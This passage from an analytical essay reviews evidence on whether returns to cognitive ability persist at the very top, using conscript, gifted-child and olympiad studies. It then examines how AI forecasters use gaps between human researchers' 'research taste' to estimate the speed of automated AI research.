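Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. His strictest sample included 336,000 men with test scores and 11 years of earnings. The Finnish and Swedish graphs looked very similar up to about the 90th percentile for earnings, but above it average ability rose faster in Finland. Men at the 80th percentile for earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile for ability, those at the 90th were at about the 68th, and those in the top 1% were at the 80th. Ability also varied less among men with the highest earnings. The middle half of them spanned 0.9 SDs, compared with about 1.5 SDs in the lower half of the pay scale.

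Terviö then compared average earnings across levels of ability, which is the comparison needed to test the threshold claim. Earnings rose with ability at every level, and somewhat faster near the top. The Finnish register had replaced the highest 1 per cent of wages with a single typical value, which would hide differences among top earners and make the curve look flatter than it is.

Terviö then studied Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), Norway and Sweden look very similar, with more than 350,000 men in each country. The top percentile of earners scored about 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about half an SD higher than the lowest percentile. Scores again rose most steeply among the top earners, almost none of whom had very low scores. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) released a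 replication package in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who runs Marginal Revolution, takes this as support for his view that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. That seems too strong, because an average of 1 SD above the median earner is clever but not extremely so, and the top 1 per cent of earners is a much broader group than the very top performers.

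The reason for Sweden's different result is unclear. Terviö suggests that the countries may separate wages from other income differently, or that young Swedes who later earned the most may have taken the conscript test less seriously. He could not think of an economic reason why ability should matter less at the top in Sweden.

Other Swedish data lend some support to the first suggestion. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) found that conscripts' scores predict income from capital, such as dividends and interest, about three times as strongly as income from work. An extra SD of ability goes with roughly 20 per cent more labour income, but about 80 per cent more capital income among men who have any. The wages that Keuschnigg and colleagues used leave out capital income. If able business owners take much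 of their pay as dividends, they will look like modest earners, and the men with the highest wages will look less able than they otherwise would. But the results hardly changed when Terviö left self-employment income out of the Finnish data, so this may not be the whole explanation.

All these studies concern pay, which is a poor measure of discovery. Many of the best-paid men are managers, and a scientist who makes an important discovery at a university may earn an ordinary professor's salary. We could therefore learn little about inventors from the Swedish result, even if it held in every country.

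### Which version of the claim is left

The evidence refutes the general claim that ability stops helping above an IQ of about 120. Brown and colleagues found no such point in the ordinary life outcomes of whole generations. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports that higher ability still goes with greater creative achievement among adolescents in the top 1 per cent, a group that starts at an IQ of about 135. In Finland, the share of men who invent something keeps rising up to the highest scores on the conscript test.

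No one knows whether the gains stop at some much higher level. Terviö used Finnish conscript test scores to compare men by single percentiles and found that earnings still rose between the top ones, but his highest group was the whole top 1 per cent. Even the SAT taken at age 12 can't rank children far beyond the top 1 in 10,000. None of these datasets would show a plateau at an IQ of 170. Olympiad scores provide the closest test, and they still predict mathematics doctorates among gold medallists, but nobody can convert them into IQs.

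The idea of a threshold holds up only as a claim about people whom universities and employers have already selected. Among them, scores are a weak guide to who will do best, which depends much more on drive, choice of problem, luck and connections. A head of department choosing between two physicists would learn little from their IQs, but more ability might still improve either physicist's work.

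## Are the returns at the top rising, flat or diminishing?

In most of the data, people with higher scores produce more, even at the top. The fullest figures are from Finland, where an extra SD of measured ability adds more inventors per hundred men near the top of the scale than in the middle, so absolute returns rise. But it multiplies the number of inventors by a smaller factor near the top, so proportional returns fall. When the outcome is the number of patents rather than whether a man has any, proportional returns are close to constant. All of these results also depend on the scale used for ability, which is a convention.

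### Invention rates in Finland, band by band

Aghion and colleagues report how inventors and other men were distributed across score bands on the visuospatial test. Of the 4,754 inventors, 18.7 per cent scored in the top 5 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent of the 347,914 other men. The top band therefore had about 889 inventors among 18,285 men, or 4.9 per cent. The paper omits the fifth decile, but its shares can be found by subtracting those of the other bands from 100 per cent. The table gives the percentage of men in each band who were inventors and the average score that a normal curve predicts for that band.

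| Band of scores | Average score, in SDs from the mean | Men who invented |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | −1.76 | 0.19% |
| Second tenth | −1.04 | 0.28% |
| Third tenth | −0.68 | 0.42% |
| Fourth tenth | −0.39 | 0.57% |
| Fifth tenth | −0.13 | 0.80% |
| Sixth tenth | 0.13 | 1.05% |
| Seventh tenth | 0.39 | 1.32% |
| Eighth tenth | 0.68 | 1.95% |
| Ninth tenth | 1.04 | 2.53% |
| 91st to 95th percentile | 1.45 | 3.57% |
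| Top 5 per cent | 2.06 | 4.86% |

From the fifth decile to the ninth, the average score rises by 1.17 SDs and the share of inventors by 1.72 percentage points, an absolute return of about 1.5 points per SD. The share in the ninth decile is 3.14 times the share in the fifth. If the share grows by a constant factor per SD, that factor is 3.14^(1/1.17), or about 2.7.

Between the ninth decile and the top 5 per cent, the average score rises by 1.02 SDs and the share of inventors rises by 2.34 percentage points. The absolute return is therefore about 2.3 points per SD, one and a half times the return in the middle of the scale. In proportional terms, each SD multiplies the share by only 1.9, down from 2.7, and the drop is too large to be due to chance.

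Absolute returns don't clearly keep rising within the top tenth. The gain is 2.6 points per SD from the ninth tenth to the 91st–95th percentiles, and 2.1 from the 91st–95th percentiles to the top 5 per cent. Sampling error alone could shift either figure by 0.7 or more, so the curve could be straight in this range or still steepening a little.

### An SD is not a natural unit

Nobody knows whether the step from IQ 100 to 115 is the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145, because IQ points are not known to be equal units the way kilograms are. The test ranks people, and the distances between ranks come from fitting the scores to a normal curve. Choosing different distances would keep the ranking the same but change the shape of any curve drawn against ability.

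The curve bends upwards more sharply when ability is measured in percentiles, the most familiar alternative to SDs. In Finland, the middle of the ninth decile is 40 percentiles above the middle of the fifth, but the middle of the top 5 per cent is only another 12.5 percentiles up. The share of inventors therefore rises by 0.43 percentage points per ten percentiles over the lower stretch and 1.87 over the upper one. That makes the upper stretch more than four times as steep as the lower, compared with about 1.6 times on the SD scale. Aghion and colleagues describe the curve as convex, meaning that it bends upwards, but they plot invention against percentiles, and most of the bend comes from that choice of axis.

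Lubinski and Benbow's statement that the top 1 per cent contains over a third of the range of ability also depends on the choice of scale. It is true on an IQ scale that runs to 200, but on a percentile scale the top 1 per cent contains one hundredth of the range.

A scale that stretches the top would remove the bend. If the top 5 per cent in Finland averaged 2.6 units above the mean instead of 2.06, the absolute return would be a flat 1.5 points per unit from the fifth decile upwards, and the proportional return would fall even faster, to about 1.5-fold. The Danish economic model uses a stretched scale of this kind. Raw scores wouldn't show which scale is right, because their spread depends on how many hard questions the army put in the test.

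Some findings hold however we scale ability, because rescaling keeps people in the same order and applies equally to every outcome measured on the same men. Aghion and colleagues ran their regressions for lawyers and doctors as well as inventors. Among men with similar families, those in the ninth tenth of visuospatial scores were 0.18 percentage points more likely to become lawyers than those in the fifth, but those in the top 5 per cent were 0.11 points less likely. Rescaling can't turn that fall into a rise, so the chance of becoming a lawyer peaks below the top on any scale. The chance of becoming a doctor keeps rising, by 0.27 points per SD between the fifth and ninth tenths and by 0.24 from there to the top 5 per cent. The chance of inventing rises by 1.3 and then 2.0 points per SD, so returns to ability bend upwards more for invention than for medicine, whatever the true scale.

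### Patents rise faster than inventors

The same regressions cover each man's number of patents, the citations his most cited patent received in five years, and whether he is a star inventor. The table gives each group's lead over men in the fifth decile with similar family backgrounds.

| Outcome, per 100 men | Lead of the ninth tenth | Lead of the top 5 per cent | Second lead divided by the first |
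|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors | 1.47 | 3.51 | 2.4 |
| Patents | 1.98 | 5.89 | 3.0 |
| Citations to each man's best patent | 1.28 | 3.71 | 2.9 |
| Star inventors | 0.13 | 0.42 | 3.2 |

The number of patents climbs faster than the number of inventors, because high scorers who invent also patent more often.

To turn these leads into proportional returns, we need the patent rate in the fifth decile. We can work it out because the average over all the bands must equal the sample average of 1.72 patents per 100 men. This gives about 1.0 patents per 100 men in the fifth decile, 3.0 in the ninth and 6.9 in the top 5 per cent. Patents therefore rise 2.6-fold per SD up to the ninth decile and 2.3-fold per SD beyond it, a difference well within sampling error. The same method gives 2.3-fold and then 1.8-fold for inventing at all, and 2.3-fold in both ranges for star inventors. The star figures are rough,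 since only about 500 men in the sample qualify.

Dividing patents by inventors gives about 1.1 patents each in the fifth tenth, 1.3 in the ninth and 1.6 in the top 5 per cent.

Some of the top scorers' lead might come from upbringing rather than ability, even after adjusting for parents' income, occupation and education. To test this, Aghion and colleagues compared brothers born no more than three years apart, in a sample of 82,054 men. Between brothers, scoring in the top 5 per cent rather than the fifth decile went with a chance of inventing that was 3.2 percentage points higher. The difference was 3.5 points when the same men were not compared within families. Whatever brothers share, such as their parents' attitudes, therefore explains little of the gap.

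### Estimates for the top 1 per cent and the olympiad

The safest way to estimate how far apart SMPY's groups are is from how rare their scores are. On a normal curve, people in the top 1 in 10,000, like SMPY's third cohort, average about 4.0 SDs above the mean. Those in the top 1 in 200 average 2.9, and SMPY's first two cohorts together average about 2.7. The third cohort is about 1.2 SDs above the first two, and each SD goes with a doctorate rate 14 to 20 percentage points higher, depending on which count of the third cohort we use.

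For patents, the best comparison is between the 563 people mostly in the top 1 in 200 and the third cohort. Their patent rates differ by about 3 points per SD, but given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 9.

Wai and colleagues found significantly more patents in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent than in the bottom quarter. This difference is harder to convert into an increase per SD, because the gap in ability between the quarters depends on how many extra high scorers SMPY recruited. In a random sample of the top 1 per cent, the two quarters would average 0.73 SDs apart, so if the patent rate doubled between them, it would multiply by about 2.6 per SD. If the extra recruits had widened the gap to 1.2 SDs, the same doubling would mean a 1.8-fold increase per SD.

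Olympiad contestants who scored one SD (11 points) higher published about 1.3 times as many papers and received about 1.6 times as many citations. If a contest SD were equal to half a population SD, the factors would be 1.8 and 2.6 per population SD, but nobody knows the true conversion.

| Comparison | Outcome | Gain per SD | Factor per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, fifth to ninth tenth | Any patent | 1.5 points | 2.7 |
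| Finland, ninth tenth to top 5 per cent | Any patent | 2.3 points | 1.9 |
| Finland, fifth to ninth tenth, adjusted for family | Patents per 100 men | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Finland, ninth tenth to top 5 per cent, adjusted for family | Patents per 100 men | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Finland, fifth to ninth tenth, adjusted for family | Star inventor | 0.11 points | 2.3 |
| Finland, ninth tenth to top 5 per cent, adjusted for family | Star inventor | 0.29 points | 2.3 |
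| Denmark, middle to top 1 per cent | Starting a PhD | 2.3 points | 2.6 |
| SMPY, cohorts 1 and 2 to cohort 3 | Doctorate | 14 to 20 points | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| SMPY, top 1 in 200 to cohort 3 | Any patent | 3 points (−1 to 9) | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8) |
| Olympiad, per SD of contest score | Mathematics doctorate | 11 points | 1.5 |
| Olympiad, per SD of contest score | Mathematics papers | – | 1.3 |
| Olympiad, per SD of contest score | Citations | – | 1.6 |

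The lower factors in the bottom half of the table are weak evidence that proportional returns shrink as ability rises. Doctorates are common in these groups, so the rate has less room to multiply. The patent estimate is too uncertain to rule out a factor near the Finnish one, and the olympiad factors use a different unit.

A comparison across countries suggests instead that the patent rate rises by a roughly constant factor per SD. According to Vanderbilt University's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* (2006), 17.8 per cent of the men in SMPY's third cohort, who had taken the SAT early, held a patent. They stand about 1.9 SDs above the average man in Finland's top 5 per cent. Starting from the Finnish rate of 4.9 per cent, a constant gain of 2.3 points per SD would give about 9 per cent, and a constant factor of 1.9 per SD would give about 16. The actual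 rate is closer to the second figure. This is weak evidence, because the Americans were chosen for mathematical or verbal talent, used a different patent system and often had special teaching.

### How the measurements distort the slope

Every test score contains some error, from guessing, tiredness or the particular questions set. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If reliability is 0.8, the true ability of people who score 2 SDs above the mean averages about 1.8 SDs above it, because some of them were lucky on the day. An SD of score then corresponds to √0.8, or about 0.89, SDs of ability, so studies understate the return to ability in both absolute and proportional terms. If output multiplies by 2.3 per SD of score, it multiplies by 2.3^(1/0.89), or about 2.5, per SD of ability.

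If errors in test scores are equally large at every level, they flatten the whole slope without changing its basic shape. They are probably larger near a test's ceiling, which would flatten the top more than the middle and make returns appear to diminish. Errors can also hide a real plateau, because people with the same score near the point where it starts would include some whose true ability is above that point and some whose true ability is below it.

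Using a single kind of test has a similar effect. When Aghion and colleagues added the arithmetic and verbal parts of the conscript test, men in the top 5 per cent on the visuospatial part saw their lead over the fifth tenth fall from 3.5 points to 2.2. But the top 5 per cent in arithmetic had a lead of 1.9 points, and the top 5 per cent in verbal reasoning had a lead of 1.5. A man at the top on all three would therefore be about 5.6 points more likely to invent than a man in the fifth tenth on all three. Men at the top on all three are much rarer than 1 in 20, so the gain per SD rises by less than those totals suggest. The shape of the curve hardly changes, because the top group's lead is 2.4 times the ninth tenth's either way.

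When the curve bends upwards, averaging over a wide band at the top slightly exaggerates the slope leading up to it, because the best scorers raise the band's average output by more than the weakest lower it. This bias is small. If output really doubled with every SD, the Finnish bands would make it appear to multiply by 2.07. A more serious problem is that a wide band hides what happens at its upper end. Only about 1 in 37 of the men in the top 5 per cent have an IQ above 145, which is three SDs above the mean. If output doubled with each SD up to that level and then stopped rising, the average for the top 5 per cent would be only about 1 per cent lower than if it had kept doubling. No study of this size could detect that difference, so Finland's rising absolute returns are not evidence of what happens beyond three SDs.

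Yes-or-no outcomes bias the proportional return downwards near the top, partly because they ignore second and third patents and partly because a rate can't exceed 100 per cent. That limit matters little for patents but a lot for doctorates. Measured in odds, which have no upper limit, the return for SMPY's doctorates is 1.9-fold to 2.4-fold per SD, compared with 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold measured in rates.

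Some of Finland's falling proportional return could also come from counting only whether a man has any patent. Suppose every man has some underlying level of inventive output, the logarithm of that output follows a normal curve, and only the 1.35 per cent with the highest output get a patent. If the correlation between visuospatial score and the logarithm of output is about 0.31, this model predicts invention rates of 0.2 per cent in the lowest decile of scores, 0.9 in the fifth, 2.4 in the ninth and 5.0 in the top 5 per cent, which are close to the real rates. In the model, underlying output multiplies by the same factor with every SD of score, but the chance of getting a patent multiplies by 2.3 per SD in the middle and 2.1 near the top.

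### Shockley's product of factors

William Shockley, one of the two physicists whom Terman's team had turned away as boys, offered an early explanation of why ability might multiply output instead of adding to it. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, counted researchers' publications and found that some were at least fifty times as productive as others. People differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or speak. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical distribution from Shockley's work, in which more than a third of a laboratory's staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote much of what was published.

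Shockley's explanation was that research requires success at several things, and that output is their product. Suppose a project has six stages, such as finding a worthwhile problem, doing the experiment and writing up the result, and fails if any stage fails. A researcher who gets through each stage 90 per cent of the time will finish 53 per cent of projects, while one who gets through each stage 60 per cent of the time will finish under 5 per cent. The stronger researcher is 1.5 times as likely to succeed at each stage, and so is 1.5^6, or more than 11, times as productive.

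If inventive output is the product of a person's performance at several stages, improving one stage by a given proportion raises output by the same proportion. If an extra SD of ability makes someone 25 per cent better at three of the stages, output multiplies by 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.95, however good they are at the others. The same proportional gain adds more output for people who already produce a lot, so returns to ability are constant in proportional terms but rising in absolute terms. This is roughly the pattern for Finnish patents.

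Multiplication implies that one more SD of ability has the same proportional effect on people who differ in their other strengths, but not that the effect is the same at every level. Someone going from 3 to 4 SDs may not gain the same 25 per cent per stage as someone going from 1 to 2, and whether they do depends partly on the scale used to measure ability. Success rates also can't exceed 100 per cent, so a researcher who already gets through each stage 90 per cent of the time could finish at most 1.9 times as many projects by never failing, although the projects could still become more important.

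The product also explains the long upper tail. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal curve. Output is then lognormal, with most people bunched at low levels and a few far above them. *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails* (Montroll and Shlesinger, 1982) derives this result for any task that depends on many independent subtasks. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on such distributions, adds that a series of hurdles, each of which eliminates some people, has the same effect.

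A lognormal curve can produce gaps as large as Shockley's. If the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, someone 2 SDs above the median produces 7.4 times as much as the median researcher and about 55 times as much as someone 2 SDs below it. The top tenth of researchers produce about 39 per cent of the total, nearly six times as much per person as the rest. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by a careers charity, quotes a common claim that the top 10 per cent of scientists get five times as many citations as the other 90 per cent. That fits this curve if the claim refers to citations per person. If it refers to total citations, it implies a much more unequal distribution.

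Processes other than the one Shockley proposed also produce long tails, so a long tail doesn't prove his account. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley sort distributions of individual output into four families and link each to a different cause. They link the lognormal to differences that grow in proportion to what people already have, and tails that thin out exponentially to differences that grow by steady increments. The shapes are hard to tell apart. Montroll and Shlesinger show that, over a large range, a widely spread lognormal looks much like a power law, which has an even longer tail.

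Better evidence for multiplication comes from how ability combines with other advantages. If output is a product rather than a sum, an extra SD of ability should add more for people who also have the right training and background. Aghion and colleagues found that a high score raised the chance of inventing by more among men with high-income fathers and among men with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering. When they included both effects at once, only the one for education remained significant. Rich fathers therefore seem to help able sons mainly by getting them into science or engineering degrees.

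### How much ability leaves unexplained

Ability can't account for most of the fifty-fold gap between researchers. If each SD multiplies output by 2.3, ability alone would produce a gap that large only between people 4.7 SDs apart, or about 70 IQ points, and colleagues in the same laboratory seldom differ by that much. A difference of 1.5 SDs would produce about a 3.5-fold difference in output on average.

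In the population as a whole, the correlation of 0.31 that reproduces the Finnish invention rates implies that visuospatial scores account for about 10 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of inventive output. Correcting for a reliability of 0.8 would raise that to about 12 per cent. In Aghion and colleagues' regression, scores account for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in who invents, and all the variables they measured account for 1.7 per cent. These last two figures are so low mainly because invention is rare, and even the best-scoring men usually don't invent. A man in the top 5 per cent of scores is still about 25 times as likely to invent as a man in the lowest tenth.

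Ability probably explains a smaller share of the differences in output among scientists, because their scores are more alike. Suppose their ability spreads 0.4 times as widely as in the population, as it does among people above IQ 120, and the logarithm of their output has an SD of 1. If each population SD of ability multiplies their output by 2.3, ability explains about 11 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of output. That is probably too high, because the factor of 2.3 includes ability's effect on whether a man invents at all. Among Finnish inventors, patents per head rise only about 1.2-fold per SD, which would imply that ability explains less than 1 per cent. That is probably too low, since men who became inventors despite low scores must have been strong in other ways. Olympiad scores account for about 8 per cent of the differences in contestants' later mathematical output, which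 is between the two estimates.

The rest of the spread reflects luck, but also drive, training, colleagues, choice of problem, and abilities that the tests don't measure. 80,000 Hours distinguishes between the differences in people's output and the share of those differences that anyone could have predicted, and argues that people often overstate the importance of such gaps. Career citations reflect lucky discoveries and early successes that attracted better students, so they can differ fifty-fold between two scientists who looked equally promising at 25.

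## How do AI forecasters use differences between human researchers?

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, and want to estimate how fast the field would then move. That speed depends partly on how much more progress an excellent researcher makes than an ordinary one, because a company could run thousands of copies of an AI system as good as its best employee, and might later build a better one. For the estimates below, forecasters mostly asked friends in the industry or argued from famous scientists, a chess champion and the evolution of the brain. None of the estimates rests on the studies of conscripts, gifted children or olympiad contestants.

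### Why speed and numbers are not enough

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, of which a company has a limited number. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how much this would slow a staff that could work 30 times as fast. From informal polls of researchers, they guess that someone with a tenth of the usual chips would work at 40 per cent of the usual pace. Staff working 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth of the usual chips for each hour of their own time. Extending the pattern, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that these staff would work at 22 per cent of their full speed, though their formula gives 26 per cent. The company would therefore progress about 7 times as fast as normal.

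Choosing better experiments avoids this limit because the same chips produce more useful results. It also weakens a common objection based on Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If coding takes half of researchers' time and doesn't get faster, speeding up everything else can at most double progress. But a researcher who picks experiments three times as valuable will still learn about three times as much, however long the coding takes.

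Forecasters call this skill research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as how fast someone learns from experiments, by choosing better ones and drawing more correct conclusions. *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, defines it more broadly, to include a researcher's judgement in any open-ended decision. Neither definition matches what a reasoning test measures, and taste is hard to score even in people. In a 2026 test by the AI company Anthropic, human experts correctly predicted only 77 per cent of the time which safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, though nearly all the AI models did no better than chance.

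### A survey of eight friends

Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wrote *Takeoff Forecast* to accompany *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI systems go from automating coding to far surpassing people at every mental task in about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that matches the best human researcher in skill but works 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. A "superintelligent AI researcher" also has better judgement than any person.

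To estimate the gain from matching the best human, Kokotajlo and Lifland questioned eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. They had expected a factor of about 4. The median answer was 6.25, or 3.25 for research taste alone.

A real company already has some excellent people, so it would gain less than 6.25-fold by bringing everyone up to the standard of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it would gain half as much in proportional terms, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. They then combine four factors:

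| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7-fold |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3-fold |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5-fold |
| Copies share the same blind spots | About half |
| Total | About 26-fold |

A second method gave 24. It started from an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of AI companies imagined having 30 fast AI copies of each colleague. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average answer of about 5, to convert overall AI progress into software progress, and then multiplied by the same 2.5 for researcher quality. They call the agreement between the two methods surprising, and settled on 25. But the agreement isn't evidence for the 2.5, because both methods use it, and without it both would give about 10.

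Eight friends of two forecasters are a small and unrepresentative sample, and they may share the forecasters' outlook. They also had to identify the best researchers by their past achievements, which partly reflect luck, so they probably overestimated how much of the gap came from skill.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite conversations with researchers and the high pay of the best ones. Salaries are stronger evidence than impressions because companies are spending their own money. But a company may also pay a top researcher to bring in knowledge from a competitor, to attract other recruits, or to keep that researcher from being hired elsewhere.

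### Extending the gap past the best human

To estimate how much a superintelligent AI researcher would speed up research, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, measured in proportional terms. If the best researcher has 3.25 times the taste of the median one, the AI has 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10, times the taste of the best. They multiply that by the earlier factor of 25 and conclude that research would go 250 times as fast as with humans alone. In effect, they assume constant proportional returns well beyond the range of human ability.

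The forecast of when such a system would arrive depends on a separate guess about how long people would need to build it unaided. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI system as good as the median researcher takes 10 years' worth of research, and one as good as the best takes 5 more, so total research grows 1.5-fold. Going beyond the best by twice that gap should then take two more such steps, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to 33.75. If AI systems do those roughly 19 additional years of human work at a pace that rises from 25 to 250 times the human pace, they would need about three and a half months.

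The table shows how that result changes with the gap in taste. The 19 years stay fixed, and the pace rises by a constant proportion with each year's worth of work.

| Taste of the best researcher, relative to the median | Pace with a superintelligent researcher | Time to build one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100 times human | 5 months |
| 3.25 times (their figure) | 250 times human | 3.5 months |
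| 6.25 times | About 980 times human | 2.5 months |

The gap strongly affects the final pace but has little effect on the time, most of which is spent on the slow early part of the work. The factor of 2.5 for matching the best human affects the time more. Without it, the work would start at 10 times the human pace instead of 25, and would take nine months instead of three and a half. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty about the 19 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval for the time runs from about two weeks to 56 years, and three professional forecasters they consulted expected about a year.

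In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the takeoff forecast had influenced the spacing of milestones in the scenario but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. Rewriting the story around a different speed would have been a lot of work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that the best possible experiment selection could be at least 1,000 times better than the best human's. They see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range, and know of nothing to suggest that people are close to the limits of intelligence. They also draw on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, the unexplored part of the scale should be about as long as the part we know. They admit that this is highly speculative.

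They add that a thousand Earths, or a million, might contain a researcher with about ten times better taste than today's best. Their group's later model implies a smaller gain, because its distribution of taste has a much shorter upper tail than a tenfold gain would require. In that model, taste is lognormally distributed, and the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median. With a thousand times as many researchers, the best would have about twice the taste of today's best, and with a million times as many, about 3.4 times.

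### Research taste in the December 2025 model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, replaced the earlier forecast with a single simulation of AI progress. They kept the idea of a superintelligent researcher but measured its distance from the median researcher in standard deviations (SDs). They imagine drawing unlimited researchers from the same hiring process, work out what share of them an AI system would beat, and convert that percentile to SDs on a normal curve. The best researcher in a thousand is 3.1 SDs above the median, and a superintelligent one must be three times as far above it, at 9.3 SDs.

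If the best human researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median and has 3.7 times the median's research taste, taste multiplies by about 1.5 per SD. At 9.3 SDs, which only about one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach, taste would be about 51 times the median's, or 14 times the best human's. The factor of 1.5 is smaller than the roughly 2.3-fold rise in Finnish patents per SD of measured ability, but the Finnish SD describes all men who did military service, and researchers at one AI company differ much less in ability.

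Another small survey, of 12 people, gives a little support to the shape of this curve. Their answers implied that taste rises by about the same factor per SD between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. That would mean constant proportional returns, but the evidence is only these people's impressions. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

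They also estimated how fast AI systems gain taste, based on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various past measures. So the model uses historical data on AI progress, but not on differences between researchers.

The taste gap helps decide whether progress speeds up by itself. Better AI systems choose better experiments, which lead to still better systems, but new ideas also become harder to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues ask whether each doubling of research speed would take less time than the last if only taste improved. They call this a "taste-only singularity", and the ratio of one doubling time to the one before is

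b = 2^(β/m − 1)

m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The central values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, which make b about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. With these values, taste alone doesn't cause an explosion, but in 38 per cent of the simulations the doublings get faster.

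Taste grows by a fixed factor per SD, so m is proportional to the logarithm of the gap between the best and median researchers. We can therefore calculate how a different gap would change the central case, with everything else held fixed.

| Taste of the best researcher in 1,000, relative to the median | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 |
| 3.25 times | 1.3 |
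| 3.7 times (the model's value) | 1.2 |
| 5.3 times | 1.0 |
| 6.25 times | 0.9 |

A gap of 5.3 instead of 3.7 would turn a slowing process into an accelerating one, and a dozen people guessing about their colleagues could easily be wrong by that much. The gap matters more here than in the 2025 supplement, where it mainly affected the speed at the end. Still, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two forecasts to slower growth in AI taste, not to a change in the human gap. Growth in computing power and better coding also help, so some simulations reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity.

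The model sets a company's research taste to the average of its researchers' taste. If one researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, that person raises the average by less than 0.3 per cent. This probably undervalues the best researchers, who can set the direction for everybody else. The model's makers meant to change the averaging but ran out of time.

Their 2026 updates were mostly about coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward the date when they expect AI systems to replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also made minor changes to the settings for what happens afterwards, which sped up his forecast slightly, but the update gives no new figure for the taste gap. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, its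 latest as of early October, was also about predicting when coding will be automated. It added productivity gains from AI tools and AI companies' revenue to the model as further evidence.

### A company with slower and weaker staff

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three hypothetical companies with the same total computing budget. It considers worse researchers before better ones.

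| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, except that the workforce grows by more, so they argue that it should speed up research at least tenfold, with a best guess of twentyfold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be hopeless but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why returns drop just above the level humans happen to be at.

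Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several such explanations, including one about how much the best researchers contribute. SlowCorp loses its best researchers but keeps the same median, while AutomatedCorp raises its median but its best researchers are no better. If a few outstanding people account for most progress, losing them would be a disaster, but having thousands more like them might add little. For the two changes to be equal in size, AutomatedCorp would need researchers who exceed today's best by as much as today's best exceed the median. Greenblatt and Lifland considered that version but left it out because researchers beyond the human range are harder to imagine.

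Greenblatt and Lifland answer sceptics by imagining aliens who are as slow and ordinary as SlowCorp's staff. The aliens could ask whether researchers as fast and able as us would help them, and they would be wrong to assume not. Greenblatt and Lifland say that unless we have a specific reason to think returns fall just above our own level, we should expect similar gains from researchers who are faster and better than us.

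This is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing else, but it isn't evidence that returns stay constant. The guesses of ten and twenty are intuitive, and they combine speed, numbers and quality, so we can't tell from them what quality alone would add. SlowCorp may also be weak partly because it uses methods that suit a company with more time. A company that had always worked like SlowCorp would have found other ways to do research.

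Another objection is that a shortage of experiments may limit AI progress. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that AI research has continued through a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular balance of people and chips. One reader replied in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that the bottleneck is the number of experiments close to the largest scale of the day, which has not grown in the same way. If that's right, excellent researchers would still have to wait for a few very large experiments, though good research taste would make each one more valuable.

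### Arguments from brains and from famous scientists

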